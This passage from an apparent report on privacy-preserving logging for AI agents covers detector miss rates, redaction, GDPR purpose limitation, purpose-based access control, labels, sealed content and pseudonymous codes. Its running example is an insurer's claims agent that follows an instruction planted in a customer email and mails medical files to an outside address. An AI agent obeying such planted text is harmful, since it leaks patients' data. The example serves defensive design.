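The last rule will come up often. For the benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Vats, Agrawal and colleagues had two annotators check 510 items of personal data, including whether each item's sensitivity was high, medium or low. The annotators agreed on sensitivity for 90.5% of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Solving for *p*ₑ gives about 87%, so the annotators agreed only slightly more often than two people would if they picked labels at random in the same proportions. A scale with five classes would probably produce at least as much disagreement if people applied it item by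 item, which is another reason to settle the class of each field in advance.

### Detecting personal data and secrets automatically

Companies use three main kinds of detector to find sensitive content that rules for fields can't identify, such as a mention of an illness in an email. *Patterns* describe the form of an item, such as the fixed opening of a GitHub token or a 16-digit number that passes the checksum for bank cards. *Trained recognisers* are fairly small models that have learned from marked examples to label names, addresses and other items in a text. *Language models* follow written instructions about what to find, and usually cost the most per record.

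A detector can miss a real item or raise a false alarm. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) measured both errors on two sets of 400 planted credentials, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) measured them on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications. For personal data, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, on tutoring chats. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages and reported results separately for the most sensitive items, such as health data, criminal offences and dates of birth.

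| Detector | Method | Test | Real items missed | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Patterns | Planted credentials | 10–20% | 0% |
| SecretSifter | Patterns with context from the running application | Web applications | 22% | 14% |
| TruffleHog | Patterns | Web applications | 63% | 10% |
| Presidio | Patterns and a small recogniser | Tutoring chats | 25% | 75% |
| Presidio | Patterns and a small recogniser | Most sensitive items | 93% | Not measured |
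| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained recogniser | Most sensitive items | 43% | Not measured |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | Most sensitive items | 26% | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | Most sensitive items | 23% | Not measured |

Patterns work well when an item has a fixed form. On its own benchmark, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports perfect scores for rules that find email addresses and tokens, and 95.5% for bank cards. But patterns can fail over small details. Of 16 characters that commonly follow a credential in source code, eight caused Gitleaks to reject a valid one. TruffleHog found 67% of credentials when each stood alone in a file, but all of them when the file held several. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that, with agents, a credential may also sit in a sentence of instructions or in a program's printed output, where existing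 detectors do not look for it.

Tests with planted secrets can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. Gitleaks raised none in the planted sets, but *Argus* (2025) counted 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular GitHub projects. Agent logs are full of call numbers, token counts and file sizes, so they may resemble the tutoring chats, in which Presidio mistook many ordinary numbers for personal data. Language models that received the mathematical context of each message cut the false alarms by up to 90% and found about as many real items.

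Presidio does worst on the most sensitive items because a religion or a diagnosis has no fixed form. Language models do better on these items, and models newer than the two in the table may do better still. But an insurer that relied on a tool with a 23% miss rate to keep diagnoses out of a widely readable log would leak many of them.

All these rates are hard to compare because the tests differ. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) used a language model to relabel two public benchmarks under one set of written definitions. For five types of number in one benchmark, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. One was labeled a "passport number", though nothing in the sentence suggested a passport. Two other language models reviewed samples of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70%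 of the time, so neither set of labels is clearly correct. A detector's miss rate can therefore change a lot when only the labels change.

Companies can combine methods. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) uses patterns for phone numbers and emails, a language model for names and addresses, and a second check for the most ambiguous items. Hsu and Berlin propose running their own small recogniser on all traffic as a fast scanner, and more expensive detectors only on the records it flags. This saves money, but records the scanner misses never reach the later detectors. The scanner covers only 12 types of identifier and does not detect diagnoses.

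### What a 95% detection rate leaves behind

Suppose the insurer scans a million records for credentials with a detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean records. If 1.3% of the records contain a credential, the share of matches that Khan and Kumar K S found in one developer's transcripts, the detector finds 12,350 of these 13,000 records and misses 650. It also flags 9,870 clean records, so 44% of its alarms are false. About one in 1,500 of the records it passes as clean contains a credential, and an attacker who copies the log needs only one credential that still works.

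Repetition makes this worse, because each token appeared about 42 times on average in those transcripts. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each copy, it has about a 12% chance (0.95⁴²) of catching all 42. In practice the errors are correlated, because a detector that doesn't recognize a token's format will probably miss every copy.

The same arithmetic applies to long records. The invented documents of Vats and colleagues contain 24 items of personal data on average. If each item has a 95% chance of being removed, again assuming independence, only about 29% of such documents would have all their personal data removed.

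A scan should therefore be able to raise a record's class but not lower it. For example, a class 4 email moves to class 5 if a detector finds a diagnosis in it, and otherwise stays in class 4. Moving free text to a lower class requires a stronger check, such as a comparison with a fixed list of permitted values.

### Redacting before storage

Detecting sensitive data protects most when it happens before the software stores anything. Khan and Kumar K S first apply a list of permitted fields for each type of event, then scan only what remains. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because software updates can add new fields. For example, in a recent version of Claude Code, Anthropic added a second field with the same prompt text as the existing one. With prompt logging on, a filter that deleted only the old field would have let prompts through after the update.

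OpenTelemetry's design includes a hook suited to redaction. The hook receives the messages before the software writes them to the span, and it can change them or send them to a separate store.

Redaction can destroy evidence even when the detector makes no mistake. The planted instruction in the insurer's record 3 contains the attacker's email address, which a good detector would remove as personal data. It would be better to delete only credentials automatically and to use other findings to raise the record's sensitivity class. An investigator would then have to make an extra request for access after a false alarm, but could still read the original text.

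### The insurer's ten records

The rules give these classes:

| No. | Record | Class | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task starts | 3 | Handler's account name and network address |
| 2 | First model call | 4 | Handler's request |
| 3 | Mail tool reads a message | 4 | Customer's email |
| 4 | Second model call | 4 | The same email; reasoning summary |
| 5 | First lookup fails | 5 | Access token in the debugging text |
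| 6 | Second lookup succeeds | 5 | Diagnoses |
| 7 | Third model call | 5 | Medical files, repeated |
| 8 | Mail tool sends a message | 5 | Attached medical files |
| 9 | Fourth model call, task ends | 5 | Medical files, repeated |
| 10 | Hourly metric | 1 | Totals over 412 tasks |

Half of the records are in class 5, and none is in class 2. If the insurer stored each record whole, an analyst would need access to medical files just to see that a lookup had succeeded. If it stores the fields separately, the time, size or outcome in each of the nine event records falls in class 2, and the analyst can follow the whole task from those fields.

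Record 3 is hard to classify because the boundary of health data is unclear. An account of an accident might mention only a dented door, or it might add that the driver has been off work ever since. Vats and colleagues had to write special decision rules for such medical hints. If the insurer puts every doubtful email in the higher class, nearly all its claims mail will be in class 5. Its staff would then need routine access to class 5, so the class would do little to protect diagnoses. A default class for each mailbox would work better, with class 5 for injury claims and class 4 for car damage. The email in this example describes only car damage, so records 3 and 4 stay in class 4. If the customer had mentioned an injury, both would move to class 5, because record 4 repeats the email.

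Record 8 is hard to classify for a different reason, since it contains both the log's most sensitive content and the metadata that security staff need most urgently. The attachment is class 5, the outside address is class 3, and the size, time and permission rule are class 2. The same address is part of the content in record 7, so there it stays in class 5 with the rest of that record.

When the message goes out, the insurer can compute a derived field, "address used before: no", and add it to record 8. The field has only two possible values and neither identifies anyone, so it passes the test for derived data and can go in class 2. An analyst could then spot the suspicious message from class 2 fields alone, without learning the address or opening the files.

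## What counts as a security use

The class 2 fields that expose the theft in record 8 also show how many tasks each handler finishes in an hour. The insurer's security team needs those fields, but a manager could also use them to rank the handlers. A sensitivity class can't separate these uses because both involve the same records. The uses differ in *purpose*, the aim for which someone collects or uses data.

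### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, in Article 5(1)(b), requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. A specified purpose is precise enough to show which processing it covers. An explicit purpose is stated so that staff, regulators and the people concerned would all understand it the same way. A legitimate purpose complies with the law in general, including employment law. Further processing for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible if it has suitable safeguards.

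Because the rule forbids only incompatible uses, a controller may sometimes use data for a purpose it did not state at the start. If the new use does not rest on consent or on a specific law, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider five factors, among others. Suppose the insurer wants to use its security log to rank handlers by speed:

- *The link between the purposes* is weak, since catching thieves and timing employees have little in common except the data.
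- *The context* includes what people reasonably expect, according to Recital 50. Handlers who were told about attack detection would not expect a ranking.
- *The nature of the data* matters less here, because times and tool names are fairly mild. Diagnoses would count heavily against a new use.
- *The consequences* could include a lost bonus or a dismissal.
- *Safeguards* such as pseudonymisation help little, because a ranking is useless to the manager until someone attaches names to it.

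The ranking is probably incompatible. But the GDPR gives the factors no weights, and the company that wants the data makes the first assessment.

The United Kingdom has made some of these decisions in advance. Article 8A, added in 2025 to the UK version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), keeps much the same five factors but lists some new purposes that always count as compatible. One is ensuring that processing complies with the data protection principles. These include keeping personal data secure, so a British company can probably use its debugging logs to protect personal data without weighing the factors. Nothing on the list obviously covers ranking employees without their consent, so a company can reuse other data for security more easily than it can reuse security data for other purposes.

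Processing also needs a legal basis. One possible basis is legitimate interest, which Recital 49 of the GDPR extends to network and information security, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital defines this security as a system's ability to resist accidents and unlawful or malicious acts that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. The law firm Bird & Bird cites two of the recital's examples, preventing unauthorised access and stopping damage to computers, and lists fraud prevention under a different recital. A customer's lie about a dented door is therefore not a network security matter, even if it passes through the insurer's agent.

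### Why "security" is too broad a purpose

When the EU was preparing a new cybersecurity directive, the EDPS (2021), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, asked for a clear definition of "cybersecurity". It also wanted the directive to clarify what national incident teams could scan for and which personal data they could process.

A company that writes only "security" in its logging policy has the same problem. The insurer's manager could describe the ranking as insider-threat detection, because a handler who opens unusually many files might be stealing them. A product team could say that training a model on every customer's email makes the agent safer. Both descriptions are partly true, so the word "security" doesn't make clear whether either use is allowed. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs to enforce its policies and mitigate harmful uses of AI. It may keep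 them longer where reasonably necessary to protect its services "or any third party from harm", which seems to cover almost any danger to anyone.

A usable statement of a security purpose names three things: a threat, a task and an output. The threat says what harm someone might do and to what. The task says which analysis staff or software will carry out. The output says what the analysis produces and who receives it. A use falls under the statement only if it matches all three. The insurer might write:

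> We use the log to detect the theft of customers' files through instructions planted in incoming mail. Software compares each outgoing message with the lookups that preceded it and sends the security team the trace number of any suspicious message.

Ranking the handlers does not count as a security use because it fails on the threat, the analysis and the output. Copying each alert to the handler's manager fails only on the output, but that is enough to disqualify it. A statement that named only the threat would permit any analysis, including someone reading every handler's messages, and a statement that left out the output would allow the results to be sent anywhere.

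No law prescribes this form, but German guidance comes close. *Baustein 43 „Protokollieren“* (2026), a logging module from Germany's data protection authorities that took effect in June 2026, requires a logging plan to state the purposes for which an organisation may collect, store and analyse logs. Ideally, the plan also lists the questions that analysts may ask. Precise statements are also easier to enforce. For example, *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) turns written privacy policies into rules on data types, purposes, recipients and retention that software checks while an agent runs.

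Security analysts may object that they often look for attacks nobody has described yet. The insurer can answer most of this objection by naming the harm and leaving the method open. For example, "unauthorised reading of medical files" covers techniques nobody has invented yet. The insurer can also write a second statement for investigations, where the task is to reconstruct any trace that raised an alarm. The test does rule out keeping all content indefinitely in case it proves useful. Some investigators would consider this a real loss, and they may be right, because they can't know in advance which records they will need.

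### Other uses of the same log

At least six other uses compete for the records of the claims agent:

| Use | Question | What it needs from the insurer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Did someone reach data or systems without permission? | Lookups, the outgoing message and its permission rule; the customer's email after an alarm |
| Abuse enforcement | Did a user break the rules of the service? | Prompts, outputs and misuse scores, linked to an account |
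| Debugging | Why did a step fail? | The time-out in record 5 and the steps around it |
| Product analytics | What do people use the agent for? | Counts of tasks and tools |
| Model training | Which examples would improve a model? | Full text of the model calls |
| Billing | How much did the customer use? | Token counts |
| Supervision of staff | Does this employee work well? | The handler's name, requests and times |

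Billing and analytics are easy to separate from security because they need almost no content. Abuse enforcement is harder to separate because it uses much the same records and often the same detectors. The main difference is that security staff usually protect the user from an outsider, whereas in abuse enforcement the user is the suspect. In the insurer's incident, a model provider enforcing its rules might suspend the handler's account for extracting medical files, while the insurer's security team would find the planted instruction and clear the handler.

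Debugging overlaps with security partly because Recital 49 includes accidents. In a purpose statement, it is better to limit security to events caused by an adversary. The time-out in record 5 is a matter for engineers unless somebody caused it by flooding the database, and at first nobody knows whether that happened. Engineers therefore need a way to pass suspicious records to the security team. Such a transfer rarely harms anyone, since the security team is trying to protect them.

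Security monitoring for insider threats overlaps with staff supervision, and the output determines which of the two a use is. Security monitoring produces an alert about an event, such as a file opened without a claim attached to it, while supervision produces a judgement of a person.

OpenAI separates several of these uses for customers of its API, the interface through which developers use its models. It keeps the abuse monitoring logs, "application state" (the data a feature stores to complete a task), and system data for analytics and billing. Since March 2023, it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

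In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, the privacy lawyer Webber points out that agents routinely combine customer records, transaction logs and session histories, so they can easily go beyond the purposes people were told about. This can change the legal basis for the processing and create new duties to inform people. Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or only a risk score. Anyone requesting a security log could also ask whether they need the full log or only a result derived from it.

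### The argument for strict separation

Respect for the people in the log is one reason to limit its use. There is also an argument from security itself:

1. People and firms accept intrusive logging that they would otherwise refuse, because it protects them.
2. They accept it on the condition that it serves this protection, so using the log for something else breaks the condition.
3. When they discover or expect other uses, they become less willing to be logged.
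4. A company that reuses its security logs will therefore end up with worse ones, and should keep them for security alone.

The US case against Twitter tests the first three premises, although it concerned contact details, not logs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that between May 2013 and September 2019 Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure accounts, and used them for advertising without adequately disclosing this. About 2 million users gave a phone number for two-factor authentication, in which the user enters a texted code as well as a password. About 37 million gave a phone number or email address so they could recover a lost account. About 104 million more gave one when Twitter asked them to verify themselves, for example after suspicious activity.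 Advertisers supplied lists of phone numbers and email addresses, some bought from data brokers, and Twitter matched these to its users to decide who saw which advertisement.

Twitter settled with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency behind the case. The FTC announced a $150 million penalty and a ban on profiting from the deceptively collected data. Twitter also had to notify users, limit its employees' access to personal data and offer login methods that need no phone number. According to the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*, the company's chief privacy officer said that the data "may have been inadvertently used for advertising".

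The case only partly supports the first premise. The 39 million people in the first two groups had some choice, and they gave Twitter their details for protection. The 104 million had to answer before they could fully use their accounts again, so their answers are weak evidence of what they were willing to accept.

The second premise clearly holds for Twitter, which had given security as its reason. But the main charge was deception. If a company announces two uses from the start, the second use does not break the terms on which people accepted the data collection. It may still be unlawful in the EU, where every purpose needs its own justification. Vagueness was not Twitter's problem either, since even the broadest meaning of "security" excludes advertising.

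The third premise has the least evidence. The complaint asserts that the advertising use would have been "material to users" deciding whether to give a number, and cites a largely negative public reaction, but it does not report how many people refused to give a number or turned off two-factor authentication. The case is therefore good evidence that people object to such reuse, but weak evidence that they give up protection because of it.

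In the insurer's case, the argument works best for business customers who can take their contracts elsewhere. Handlers can't refuse their employer's logging, though they might do some of their work in a private chatbot that the log doesn't cover. Nobody asked the three patients to accept anything, so for them the case for separation has to rest on purpose limitation as a right, regardless of how separation affects people's willingness to accept logging.

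### Two objections to separation

One argument against strict separation is that a single trace can serve several legitimate needs. When the insurer's second lookup succeeds, the same span helps an engineer measure delays, an accountant check the database bill and an investigator establish when the theft happened. Recording the event three times would be wasteful, and the three records might be inconsistent. The German module accepts that different activities often need the same log data, especially from shared equipment such as routers.

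This is a good objection to recording events separately for each purpose, but the insurer can keep the purposes separate without doing that. It can record an event once and state in advance which fields each purpose may use. The accountant receives token counts and the engineer receives times and error codes, while the customer's email stays with the security team. Debugging remains a problem, because an engineer sometimes can't explain a fault without reading the text that caused it.

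The other objection is that separate stores mean more copies, and a thief needs only one of them. In an invented example, four security analysts need certain content for 180 days and 20 engineers need it for 14. If they all share one store for 180 days, exposure to insiders is (4 + 20) × 180 = 4,320 reader-days. Separate stores reduce this to 4 × 180 + 20 × 14 = 1,000 reader-days, a cut of about 77%. Exposure to an outside thief depends on how long each copy exists, so separation raises it from 180 store-days to 194, or about 8%.

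The result depends on how long the second group needs the content. If the engineers also needed it for 180 days, a second store would double the outside exposure without reducing the inside exposure. *Baustein 43 „Protokollieren“* accepts duplicate stores when two activities need to delete the same record at different times, since a single copy would have to be kept until the later date. A single store with separate permissions could in principle avoid both kinds of added exposure, if the software enforces the permissions reliably.

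### Laws that list the permitted uses

Some laws list the only permitted uses of a log. Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police and other criminal justice authorities to log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in their automated systems. They may use these logs "solely" to check that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data intact and secure, and for criminal proceedings.

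National laws repeat the list with small differences. JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 50 DSG Protokollierung* gives the Austrian version, which restricts the logs "exclusively" to these uses. The German version, in a translation published by the consultancy DATUREX, also requires authorities to give the logs to the federal data protection commissioner on request. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a similar closed list, in which "self-monitoring" includes internal disciplinary proceedings. How much a closed list restricts use therefore depends on how broadly the law defines each item.

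These laws do not bind the insurer, and they cover only logs of how officials handle personal data. German guidance for organisations in general started with a closed list of permitted uses and has since become looser. *Orientierungshilfe „Protokollierung“*, published in 2009 by the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder, Germany's conference of data protection authorities, allowed logging only to maintain data protection and data security, and in principle forbade automated monitoring of employees' conduct or performance. According to the guide, logs are necessary for control but also give a comprehensive view of people's work, so they are acceptable only under strict limits. This reasoning supports separating purposes, and it does not depend on whether people will avoid being logged.

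The 2026 module still forbids some reuse. A company that logs its administrators' actions to check that they did only their assigned tasks may not use the log to measure how quickly they worked. But the module also mentions marketing, research and AI training as possible legitimate interests in using log data. An organisation must have a legal basis for each of these uses and include it in its logging plan. This is more flexible than the 2009 rule, and it relies more on the organisation writing the plan honestly.

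### Training a misuse classifier

Suppose the insurer wants to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to recognise planted instructions in email. The threat matches the purpose statement above, but the task and output do not, because the insurer would use the log as training data and produce a model instead of an alert. The insurer should therefore amend its statement and check the legal basis before training the classifier.

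The amendment seems justifiable. The new use is closely linked to the old one, and the insurer can remove names and medical details from the examples while keeping the planted instructions. The main risk is that the classifier will outlast the logs and someone will use it for another purpose. The new statement should restrict the finished classifier to detecting the same threat. Training it to spot handlers who break company rules would be staff supervision, and training a general-purpose model on the same emails would be product development.

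Providers face the same question on a larger scale. OpenAI's default promise covers training or improving "OpenAI models", and a customer could reasonably ask whether that term includes a misuse classifier.

### Disciplining an employee over a chance discovery

While investigating the theft, an analyst notices that the handler also used the agent to look up a neighbour's medical file. The insurer's statement covers only theft through planted instructions, so it doesn't cover the lookup, but a broader statement about unauthorised access to medical files would. The neighbour is the kind of person the log should protect, so it would be perverse to ignore the lookup because the analyst was looking for something else.

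If the analyst instead finds that the handler is slow, or has called the manager an idiot in a prompt, the insurer should not act on the finding. Neither discovery involves a threat to data, the consequences for the handler could be serious, and few employees would expect security logs to be used this way.

Serious misconduct unrelated to data, such as threats against a colleague, lies between these cases. Someone outside the security team should make a new decision with its own legal basis. If the team could decide for itself, managers would have a reason to order broad investigations and claim that whatever turned up was found by chance. The 2009 German guide has a useful safeguard, which requires two people to analyse personal log data together, involving the data protection and IT security officers and respecting employees' rights to representation. A second reader also improves accuracy,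 which matters because the metadata in the insurer's own incident pointed to the wrong person.

### Sharing attack records with other firms

Other insurers could use details of the attack to block the same thief. The aim is still security, but of someone else's systems, and the records go to new recipients. Recital 49 helps justify this sharing because it counts the security work of network operators, incident response teams and security providers as a legitimate interest. It does not cover everything that another firm might find interesting.

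Under the three-part test, the threat here is theft by the same attacker, the task is recognising the attacker's messages, and the output is a list of signs to look for. It is fairly clear that the hidden instruction and the outside address belong on this list, and that the customer's account of the accident, the handler's name and the medical files do not. The insurer should remove those three before it sends anything.

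The address needs more care than the instruction because it may belong to an innocent person whose mailbox the thief has taken over, and a dozen insurers might then refuse that person's mail. The shared record should carry an expiry date and a contact for corrections. The recipients should agree to use it only to block or investigate the attack, because an insurer that used it to reject applications for cover would be making decisions about customers.

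## Keeping security uses technically separate

The insurer's purpose statement forbids ranking the handlers, but a manager who can open the log can still rank them. Technical separation builds the rule into the software, so breaking it takes more than an ordinary query. The four main methods differ in how much misuse they still prevent when a reader lies about the purpose or controls the database.

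### Checking the purpose of each query

The weakest method asks readers why they want the data. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed a database that does this, named after the doctors' oath. For each purpose, its tables list the fields that a query may use, the people who may use them and the retention period. Each record also carries the purposes that the person concerned has agreed to. When a query arrives with a stated purpose, the database takes four steps:

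1. It refuses the query if the user has no authority to act for that purpose.
2. It refuses the query if it asks for a field that the purpose does not cover.
3. While the query runs, it hides any record whose own list lacks the purpose.
4. Before it returns the results, it compares the query with the user's past queries and flags anything unusual.

In the paper's example, a dishonest customer service employee at an online bookshop tries to copy every customer's email address. The query passes the first three checks because customer service needs addresses to answer questions about orders. The fourth check flags it because customer service normally looks only at open orders, and at fewer than 1,000 records a day.

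Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arrange purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Each item of data has a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited ones, *P*. The database permits a query only if its purpose belongs to

*A*↓ − *P*↕,

where ↓ adds every purpose below those in the set, and ↕ adds every purpose above or below them. Suppose the insurer's tree has two branches under "any use". The security branch contains detection and investigation, and the operations branch contains debugging and billing. For the time field, the insurer allows security and operations but prohibits billing. The formula then permits security, detection, investigation and debugging. It rejects "operations", because that purpose would include billing, so an engineer has to state the narrower purpose, "debugging".

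The hard part is determining a query's actual purpose. Byun and Li consider asking the user, giving each application a fixed purpose, and inferring the purpose from the user's job, the data and the time of day. They choose to ask the user, but concede that this alone "requires complete trust on the users". Their database therefore also checks the stated purpose against the user's role and can add conditions such as membership of a team or working hours.

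The role check stops an accountant from claiming to investigate a theft, but a security analyst can still make that claim while timing the handlers for a manager, because the query and the analyst's role are both allowed for that purpose. Byun and Li also don't address what happens to data after the query, so nothing restricts how the analyst uses results copied into a spreadsheet.

A reader can get round the checks in two other ways. The first is to open the database files directly, which Agrawal and colleagues point out is possible for someone with administrator rights over the machine. Encrypting the files helps, but makes them harder to search. The second is to split one forbidden query into many permitted ones. If the insurer has 80 handlers, 80 separate queries, each for one handler's task times, may all pass, and their combined results produce the ranking. Surapani and colleagues list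 limits on such accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents' tool calls, and the same problem arises with readers of a log database.

### Labels that follow the data

The analyst's spreadsheet would be less useful to the manager if the restriction travelled with the data. This is the idea of *information flow control*, in which software attaches a label to data and passes it on to everything computed from them. If *R*(*d*) is the set of restrictions on a dataset *d*, then a dataset computed from *d*₁ to *d*ₙ must satisfy

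*R*(output) ⊇ *R*(*d*₁) ∪ … ∪ *R*(*d*ₙ).

Meta built a system of this type called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains that its engineers had previously written checks into individual programs and kept access lists for individual datasets. When a restriction spread across dozens of systems, they could no longer audit every place where copies might be.

For the insurer's log, an engineer would first label the log "security only". When a reporting program reads the log, the system flags the program because it has no declared purpose. The engineer gives the program the same label, which creates a zone around it. The system then checks everywhere the program writes and flags an alert table and a managers' dashboard. The engineer labels the alert table and stops the program from writing to the dashboard. So far the system has only recorded violations. Once none remain, the engineer switches on enforcement,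 and the system blocks any later attempt to send labelled data to the dashboard.

Labels can also cover models. Meta (2025) describes training spam filters on facts about messages, such as delivery times, without the messages themselves. The training software gives the finished filter the same label as its training data. Such a label would help the insurer with its classifier for planted instructions. Without one, the classifier might remain in use after the log is deleted and end up being used to supervise staff.

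Policy Zones shows that labelling is feasible on a huge scale, since it controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures say nothing about how often a forbidden flow gets through. The known weaknesses are these:

- *Labels spread too far.* The insurer's hourly count of 412 tasks would inherit the label of the log, although it reveals nothing about anyone. Engineers call this label creep.
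- *Someone has to remove labels.* Meta allows this under set rules, for instance after a program has added statistical noise or an expert has reviewed the data. Each removal is a chance to release data by mistake.
- *Some programs are opaque.* The system can parse a database query and see which inputs feed which outputs, but it can't do this for arbitrary code. For such code, Meta has gone back to keeping the data in separate stores.

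If a language model reads ten log records and writes a paragraph, no parser can tell which records influenced the paragraph, so it has to carry the labels of all ten. A company that uses agents to analyse its logs should therefore expect a lot of label creep.

Introducing the method also takes a lot of work. Meta needed years to connect its main systems, and applying one new restriction may take hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three early designs that Meta had to rework. One passed policies automatically from service to service, another used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and a third ran all checks at the data stores. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by another Meta engineer, lists label creep and the removal of labels among the main difficulties. The method would probably be excessive for an insurer with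 a few log tables. Labels also cannot track a figure that the analyst reads aloud to the manager.

### Separate stores, keys and staff

A company can instead split each record as the software writes it. When the second lookup succeeds, the insurer's logger could send the duration and outcome to an engineering store, and the tool name, the handler's code and the number of files to a security store. Each store has its own encryption key and administrators. The engineering store doesn't contain the handler's code, so an engineer can't retrieve it with a query, whatever purpose they state, and an administrator can't find it by reading the files directly.

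Meta moved away from separate stores as its general method because so many of its datasets depend on one another. It still uses them where labels fail, which suggests that separation is the more dependable protection where it is practical. It is probably practical for the insurer, which has so few readers and tools. However, as the previous section showed, separation creates a second copy that a thief might steal.

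Separation fails when somebody can link the records in the two stores. If both stores use the code 7f3a for the same handler, anyone with access to both can match that handler's records. Austria's electronic identity system avoids this problem by giving a person a different identifier in each sector of government. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026) explain in *bPk#* that these identifiers keep personal data from being universally traceable across public services and private companies. The insurer could likewise give each handler unrelated codes in its two stores.

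The times would still match, however. The insurer's agent makes 1,630 tool calls an hour, or one every 2.2 seconds, so a timestamp precise to the second narrows a record down to one or two calls. Rounding times to the minute in the engineering store would leave about 27 candidates. The engineers would lose little, because they mostly need durations.

The organisation also has to ensure that no one has access to both stores. If one administrator holds both keys, or if the security analyst works part-time as an engineer, the separation protects only against outsiders.

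### Sealing the content

Metadata and content can go to different stores even when they serve the same purpose, as in the pattern that OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems. Sealing adds encryption and a service that opens one item at a time. For the customer's email in record 3, it works like this:

1. The logger creates a random reference and a new key, and encrypts the email with that key.
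2. It sends the encrypted email to the content store and the key to the opening service.
3. In the metadata it writes only "mail tool, 18 kB, success" and the reference.
4. An analyst who needs the email gives the service the reference and a case number. The service checks them, logs the request and returns that one email.

With metadata stored separately from content, an analyst can follow a task from start to finish without reading anyone's messages. A stolen copy of the content store is unreadable, and the metadata contains no message text. A dishonest analyst can still open emails, but only one at a time, and each opening is recorded. Later sections discuss who should approve these openings.

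An agent's model calls repeat earlier messages, so record 9 contains the email, the medical files and the reply to the handler. If the logger seals that input as one item, an analyst who wants to read the reply has to open the diagnoses too, a problem ordinary software mostly doesn't have. It is better to seal each message once and store each model call as a list of references to those messages. The insurer would then keep one copy of the medical files instead of four, and an investigator could open the email without seeing them.

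The reference should be random, because a short text such as "claim refused" would be easy to guess from a plain hash. Sealing also works only if content stays in the fields that are sealed. The access token in record 5 reached the log through a debugging message, which a simple logger would treat as metadata, so redaction at collection remains necessary. A monitor that looks for planted instructions has to read the email before the logger seals it, so the insurer still needs one program with access to everything, even if no person has that access.

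### Pseudonyms that the security team can still use

Sealing content leaves the question of names. Security staff need to know that the same account made two lookups, but usually not whose account it was. A keyed code gives them this. The logger takes the account name *u* and a secret key *K*, computes

*c* = HMAC(*K*, *u*),

and writes *c* in place of the name. HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a hash. The same name always gives the same code, but without the key nobody can test a list of names against the log, as they could with a plain hash. A separate service holds the key and can tell an authorised investigator whose code it is.

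If a person's code never changes, colleagues can eventually work out whose it is, for example because they know that only one handler worked on Easter Sunday. The insurer can limit this by changing the key, for example every day. A handler who appeared as 7f3a yesterday then appears as b20c today, and only someone with both keys can link the two codes. A logger can also change a code after a set number of uses, so that busy accounts don't build up long histories under one code.

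Changing keys can split an attack in two, which makes it harder to see. If an attack lasts for a time *L* and starts at random within a longer key period *W*, the chance of a split is *L*/*W*. The theft at the insurer took 19 seconds, so a daily key change would split such an attack about once in 4,500 cases. It would split a six-hour attack in a quarter of cases.

Daily codes make slow attacks especially hard to detect. Suppose an alarm goes off when one account opens more than 20 unexplained files in a week, and a handler opens four a day for seven days. The total is 28, but because the handler's code changes every day, the log appears to show seven people with four files each. The service that holds the keys can solve this by keeping the weekly count itself and writing only "over 20: yes" to the log. The insurer then has to decide in advance which counts it will need.

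Every scheme that lets investigators recover the names behind pseudonyms also lets someone recover them improperly. Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues (2019) warn in *PEEPLL* that requirements such as naming people during incident response can undermine the privacy that pseudonyms should provide. Their proposal limits how far pseudonymous events can be linked while still supporting incident response. Cryptography can also restrict the power to recover names, so that it doesn't depend entirely on a key holder's judgement.

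### Names that open after three suspicious events

The computer scientists Joachim Biskup and Ulrich Flegel devised a scheme in which an identity can be recovered from the log itself, but only after enough suspicion has built up. It adapts Adi Shamir's method of *secret sharing*, which divides a secret into pieces called shares. Anyone with a set number of shares can calculate the secret, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

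A simplified version with a threshold of three shows how this works. The logger encrypts the handler's name with a secret number, *s* = 13. It then picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 13 + 5*x* + 7*x*² (mod 31),

where "mod 31" means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. Each share is one point on the curve. The logger attaches shares only to events that match a rule for suspicious behaviour. In the insurer's incident, the medical lookup earns one share because the claim concerned only a damaged car. The outgoing message earns two, because sending files to a new address is more serious.

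| Time | Event | Share | What an analyst can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
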